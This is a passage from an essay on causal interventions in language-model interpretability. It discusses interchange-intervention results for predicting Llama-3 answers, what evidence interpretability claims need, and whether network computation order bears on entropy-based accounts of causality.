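Both second prompts have the answer no. If we had copied the final answer by mistake, the first prompt would get a no in both rows, so the bottom row shows whether we found the check itself. The result of a check is usually spread over many neurons, so the method searches for the right combination. If h is the network's state in the first run, h′ its state in the second, and Π picks out the part that carries the check, the new state is

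h − Πh + Πh′

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used such interventions to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. They copied activations from a new prompt into prompts that the language model was known to answer correctly, and checked whether the answers changed as the proposed causal model implied. If so, they predicted that the language model would answer the new prompt correctly too.

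The scores below are for price questions. Each is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| What the prediction used | Familiar prompts | Prices in lira instead of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence in the start of its answer | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Activations at the end of the prompt | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Activations that hold the proposed variables | 0.96 | 0.69 |
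| Interchange interventions | 0.91 | 0.86 |

On familiar prompts, an activation pattern that only correlated with right answers gave better predictions than the interventions did. When the currency in the prompts changed, that correlation mostly disappeared, but the interventions remained informative. Across five tasks, the interventions gave the best predictions in eight of ten unfamiliar settings.

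Huang and colleagues relied on causal models that earlier researchers had worked out. On exam questions from many subjects, where little is known about the mechanism, interventions did slightly worse than the model's confidence when the prompts were familiar. The causal accounts also came from researchers rather than from the model itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* comes closer to testing a model's causal explanation of itself, because it also trained models to describe how adding a feature to their activations would change their output.

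Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use a model's refusals of harmful requests to show why each claim about a network needs evidence that matches it. The model might not use the activations that predict refusal. Even if replacing them makes it refuse more often, they may not be *the* refusal mechanism, and replacing them may not work against a new way around the model's safeguards. A change that would have made the model refuse one prompt may have no effect on another.

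By this standard, the nurse experiment supports a claim about gender's effect on the model's answer to that question. It doesn't show where in the network gender has its effect, or how often gender affects the model's other answers.

### Does the order of computation replace entropy?

These experiments suggest an argument against the view that causality is emergent. Each layer of a network computes its activations from those of earlier layers, so overwriting the activations at layer 10 can change later layers but not layers 1 to 9. We can work this out without knowing anything about the early universe. We can also set an activation to exactly the value we want, whereas no complete history of the physical world that obeys the laws of physics includes an intervention from outside.

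When researchers overwrite an activation and the model's answer changes, they have shown that the answer causally depends on that activation, whatever correlations the network has learned. This is an argument against the strong form of the view that language models only compress correlations.

It is less successful against the careful form, because computers are physical. A network's equations don't fix a direction by themselves. If one layer doubles a number, we can write y = 2x or x = y/2, and some networks consist entirely of layers that can be undone this way. The direction comes from the machine, which computes x first, stores it, and then computes y. Storing a number makes a record, and on Albert and Loewer's account, records depend on the low-entropy past.

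Setting a variable by overwriting an activation also produces heat, because it erases the old value. According to a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961, erasing a bit that could equally well have been 0 or 1 releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A computer could in principle carry out reversible steps with almost no heat, but its physics would then let it run backwards almost as easily as forwards.

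The exactness of the intervention also depends on coarse-graining. A stored 1 is a range of voltages that countless arrangements of electrons could produce, so setting the bit exactly doesn't fix the arrangement of the electrons. The careful form describes clear causal relations among large-scale variables in a world of rising entropy, and a network on a chip is therefore a good example. Given a working computer, we can still find out what depends on what without mentioning entropy, just as doctors can when they study smoking.

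Another reply is that we still choose the variables, much as Pearl says that an investigator chooses what counts as outside a system. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, a and b, and the output is their sum. If we raise a and hold b fixed, the output rises. But we could also describe the layer by a and the sum s = a + b. If we then raise a and hold s fixed, b must fall and the output stays the same. Both descriptions are complete, but a affects the output only under the first.

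The available experiments also limit which variables we can tell apart. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same, so we need a magnet to tell them apart. Similarly, if the topic of a text changes whenever its sentiment does, no analysis of those texts can separate the network's response to topic from its response to sentiment.

This reply shows that the order of computation doesn't settle every causal question about a network. But the direction of influence doesn't depend on the choice of variables. However we describe layers 9 and 10, changing layer 10 can't alter what layer 9 has already computed. Researchers also can't pick the result by choosing the variables, because once they have decided what counts as the upper-limit check, or as an applicant's gender, the rerun can prove them wrong.
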